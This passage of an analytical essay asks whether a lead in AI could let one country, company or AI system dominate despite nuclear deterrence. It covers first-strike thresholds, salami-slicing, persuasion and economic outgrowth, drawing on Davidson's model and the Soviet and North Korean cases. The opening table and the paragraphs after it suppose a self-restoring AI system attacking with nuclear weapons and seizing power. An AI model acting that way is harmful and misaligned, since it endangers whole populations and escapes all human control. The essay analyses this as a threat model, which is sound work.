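| Attacker | Warheads it would accept on average | Share it must stop | Failures it can afford |
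|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy that wants to protect its cities | 0.1 | 99.97% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Dictatorship that puts its own security first | 5 | 98.3% | 1 in 60 |
| AI system that can restore itself from copies | 100 | 66.7% | 1 in 3 |

The democracy would need almost perfect intelligence about every submarine and launcher before attacking, while the AI system could attack even if it had failed to find a third of them. The same technology could therefore be enough for the AI system but useless to the democracy.

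In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author says that, in general, an attacker is easier to deter when the things it values are easier to threaten. This makes the ranking less certain than it looks. A dictator may care little about ordinary citizens but a great deal about his capital, his army and his own life, so a rival could deter him with very few weapons by aiming at those. An AI system would also be vulnerable unless it had spread copies and spare equipment over many hidden sites.

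Dialogue Review gives another reason, taken from Bostrom, why an AI system might attack when a government would not. Governments have to hold a coalition together. If 60 percent of a country supports a plan to dominate the other 40 percent, people in the majority have to worry that some of them will be excluded next. A single AI system would have no such worry, but an AI made up of many copies would lose some of this advantage because the copies might disagree or fail to coordinate.

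Automation could also make human leaders care less about protecting their citizens. A government now needs its citizens to work in factories and serve in the army, so it has a practical reason to protect them as well as a moral one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the concern that automated factories and armies would remove the practical reason. If the leaders were also safe from attack, they might accept more danger to everyone else. The paper considers this more likely to lead to reckless bargaining, for example over who gets to exploit the surface of the Moon, than to a deliberate nuclear attack. Voters in a democracy would oppose such risks, but they would have less influence if the government no longer depended on their work or taxes.

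### Winning through many small demands

A leader might get what it wanted without attacking by taking it a little at a time, which strategists call salami-slicing. Each demand would be too small for the rival to risk a nuclear war over, but together the demands could leave the rival with very little.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses Taiwan as an example. The United States could gradually build overwhelming conventional superiority around the island and use propaganda to persuade Chinese officials that a war there would end in a humiliating defeat. It might then demand that China accept Taiwan's independence. Meanwhile, automated attacks that China could not confidently trace might slow its industry and military research, leaving China weaker when the next demand came.

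The leader's main problem would be knowing when to stop. A demand that looks minor in Washington might threaten a rival ruler's hold on power or his sense of honour. If each demand had a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, the total risk would be about 10 percent after five demands (1 − 0.98^5) and about 33 percent after 20. Keeping the total for 20 demands below 10 percent would require a risk of about half a percent for each. Nobody can measure a risk that small, and it might rise as the rival lost more and noticed the pattern.

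A leader might also be able to go further than a rival's threats imply before the rival uses nuclear weapons. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But an advance by a far superior army would be more frightening, because Ukraine wasn't strong enough to threaten Moscow and Russia could expect to retake the land with ordinary troops.

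**Conventional superiority.** A country can defeat another's army without being able to make that country obey. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam or the Taliban in Afghanistan, yet lost both wars. Ferguson adds the 2026 war with Iran. American forces killed Iran's supreme leader and destroyed much of its military power, but as of June the United States could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost. Iran had closed it with threats, mines and a few drones.

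None of these opponents had nuclear weapons, so the cases show how hard coercion can be even without a nuclear deterrent. They are weaker evidence about a leader with AI. The United States struggled partly because occupying a hostile country for years took so many soldiers and so much money, and robots might reduce the need for both.

**Persuasion.** An AI system could try to convince a rival's leaders to give in. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that very capable AI will be good at persuading an ordinary person who has no help, but that leaders with their own AI advisers would be much harder to manipulate, because they would trust those advisers more and the advisers could point out false claims. China could build such advisers itself. A government with no advanced AI of its own would have to use a foreign model, and might reasonably wonder whose interests it served.

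Persuasion would also have to overcome rulers' strongest resistance, since few would willingly give up their country's independence. A leader might more easily persuade a rival that an uprising was coming or that a particular concession was harmless. According to Winter-Levy, sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have so far had very little success in forcing nuclear states to give up things they care about.

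### Outgrowing a rival

A country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage by becoming much richer than everyone else. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and AI lets one grow by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. After ten years, the first economy is 13.8 times its original size (1.3^10) and the second is 1.34 times (1.03^10). The first is now about ten times as large as the second, without having taken anything from it. After 20 years, it is more than 100 times as large.

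Tom Davidson examines how this might happen in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

In Davidson's model, the bigger an economy is, the faster it grows. In recent history, countries have roughly doubled their output every 30 years, and when they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But in an industrial explosion, a country could spend its output on building more robot workers, so its growth would keep speeding up. The equation is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k determines how fast it grows.

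The table applies the equation to two economies, one twice as large as the other, with k set at 0.025. The larger initially grows at 5 percent a year and the smaller at 2.5 percent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 15 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 18 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11 |

The equation would make the larger economy infinite in year 20, so it can hold only until limits on materials, energy or technology slow growth. Davidson thinks one country could produce the vast majority of the world's output only once output was doubling every couple of years.

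Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. One country or bloc would need to start with more than half. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share on its own through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

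The leader would also need goods it can't make. No country can produce advanced chips alone, and to do so the United States would have to reinvent much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of what it was. A leader whose economy was doubling every year would recover from such a fall in less than two years. It could instead reduce its trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to end it.

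### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection, that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Copying technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. In the earlier example, if copying raised the slower country's growth from 3 to 20 percent a year, the leader would be only 2.2 times as large after ten years, instead of ten times.

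The leader's own companies would spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI showing German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid very profitable sales, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

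Forethought's essay concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. Davidson thinks the most likely version is a group of democracies that extends today's export controls on AI chips and outgrows authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try, since it could ignore the companies and voters who would lose money.

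One reader of the LessWrong version of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the leader's technology would become much harder to copy during a rapid intelligence explosion. If AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the secrets, so none could leak them or sell them to a foreign spy. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is strongest for research methods, since a rival could still buy one of the leader's robots and take it apart.

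A group that excludes others also sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to take part. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold the group together and that a single country would have less to worry about because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

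Space could make a temporary lead permanent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country that produced 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system, and still have them after other countries had caught up technologically. Davidson is unsure whether the leading country could take a larger share of space resources than its share of the world economy, for example by arriving first.

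He also considers whether a single company could do this. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and equipment and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. But he originally estimated a doubling time of about a year, and at that rate the company would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. He later judged rapid doubling more plausible if AI had first gone through an intelligence explosion in software. Even then, the company could succeed only if its government didn't intervene while it became the world's strongest industrial power.

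Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses. A country that expected to be a hundred times poorer than its rival in 20 years might sabotage the rival's data centres, even if the rival had broken no rules. Growth is still less provocative than an enormous missile defence, because other countries can also benefit from growth. Countries that the leader excluded from its technology would have more reason to see its growth as hostile.

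### The Soviet collapse and North Korea's survival

The Soviet Union is the main example of a nuclear power that fell without a military defeat. Its arsenal peaked at around 45,000 weapons in 1986, according to Discover's *Numbers*, and the state broke up five years later. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States' economic advantage let it sustain a very expensive arms race, and that the pressure on the Soviet economy eventually contributed to the collapse.

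North Korea is the main counterexample. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, yet have little ability to coerce it. By most estimates, the Soviet economy was a third to a half the size of the American one when the Soviet Union collapsed. If a large economic gap were enough to bring down a government, North Korea's would have fallen long before the Soviet Union's.

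The difference seems to come more from conditions inside the two countries. Mikhail Gorbachev loosened political control during an economic crisis, and many Soviet republics wanted independence. North Korea's leaders kept control through isolation and repression, even during the famine of the 1990s, and China continued to supply them. Nuclear weapons can't fully explain their survival either, since North Korea did not test one until 2006.

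A future leader therefore could not rely on outgrowing a rival to bring down its government. People in an open country might demand change when they saw how much richer their neighbours had become, but a closed country could stay poor for generations. AI could also strengthen closed governments by making surveillance cheaper. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia was left with most of its arsenal. Even if a leader did bring down a rival's government, thousands of warheads might pass to a new and possibly hostile government, or to officials who no longer obeyed any government.

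### What nuclear weapons can protect

A threat of nuclear war is believable only when the stakes are high enough. A government might risk its cities to stop an invasion, but hardly anyone would believe it would do so because a rival's economy had grown by 30 percent. The table gives a rough guide to when such a threat is believable.

| What a country wants to keep | How well nuclear weapons protect it | Example |
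|---|---|---|
| Its territory | Well against conquest, less well against limited attacks | Ukraine held part of Kursk for months |
| Its government, against foreign overthrow | Well | No foreign army has overthrown a nuclear-armed government |
| Its government, against its own people | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union |
| Influence over other countries | Weakly | Moscow lost its Eastern European allies in 1989 |
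| Its share of the world economy | Not at all | Russia's economy is a fifteenth the size of America's |

Russia or China might therefore keep its independence even if an American AI lead transformed the rest of the world, but it would have little say over trade rules, the use of space or its neighbours' policies. Whether this counts as domination depends on the definition. It falls short of the complete control Bostrom had in mind, but a government used to being a great power might consider it a defeat.

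The protection could also weaken as the economic gap grew. In the earlier example, a leader that combined a first strike with missile defence had to spend about five times as much as its rival to cancel each missile the rival added, even after AI had cut both sides' costs. If the two economies were the same size, the leader could hardly afford this. If the leader's economy were ten times as large and both countries spent the same share of their income, it would have twice the money it needed. The rival could spend a larger share, as the Soviet Union did, but its people would become poorer still.

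The American economy is already far larger than Russia's, yet the United States has not yet overcome Russia's nuclear deterrent. Extra spending would not by itself enable it to find Russian submarines.
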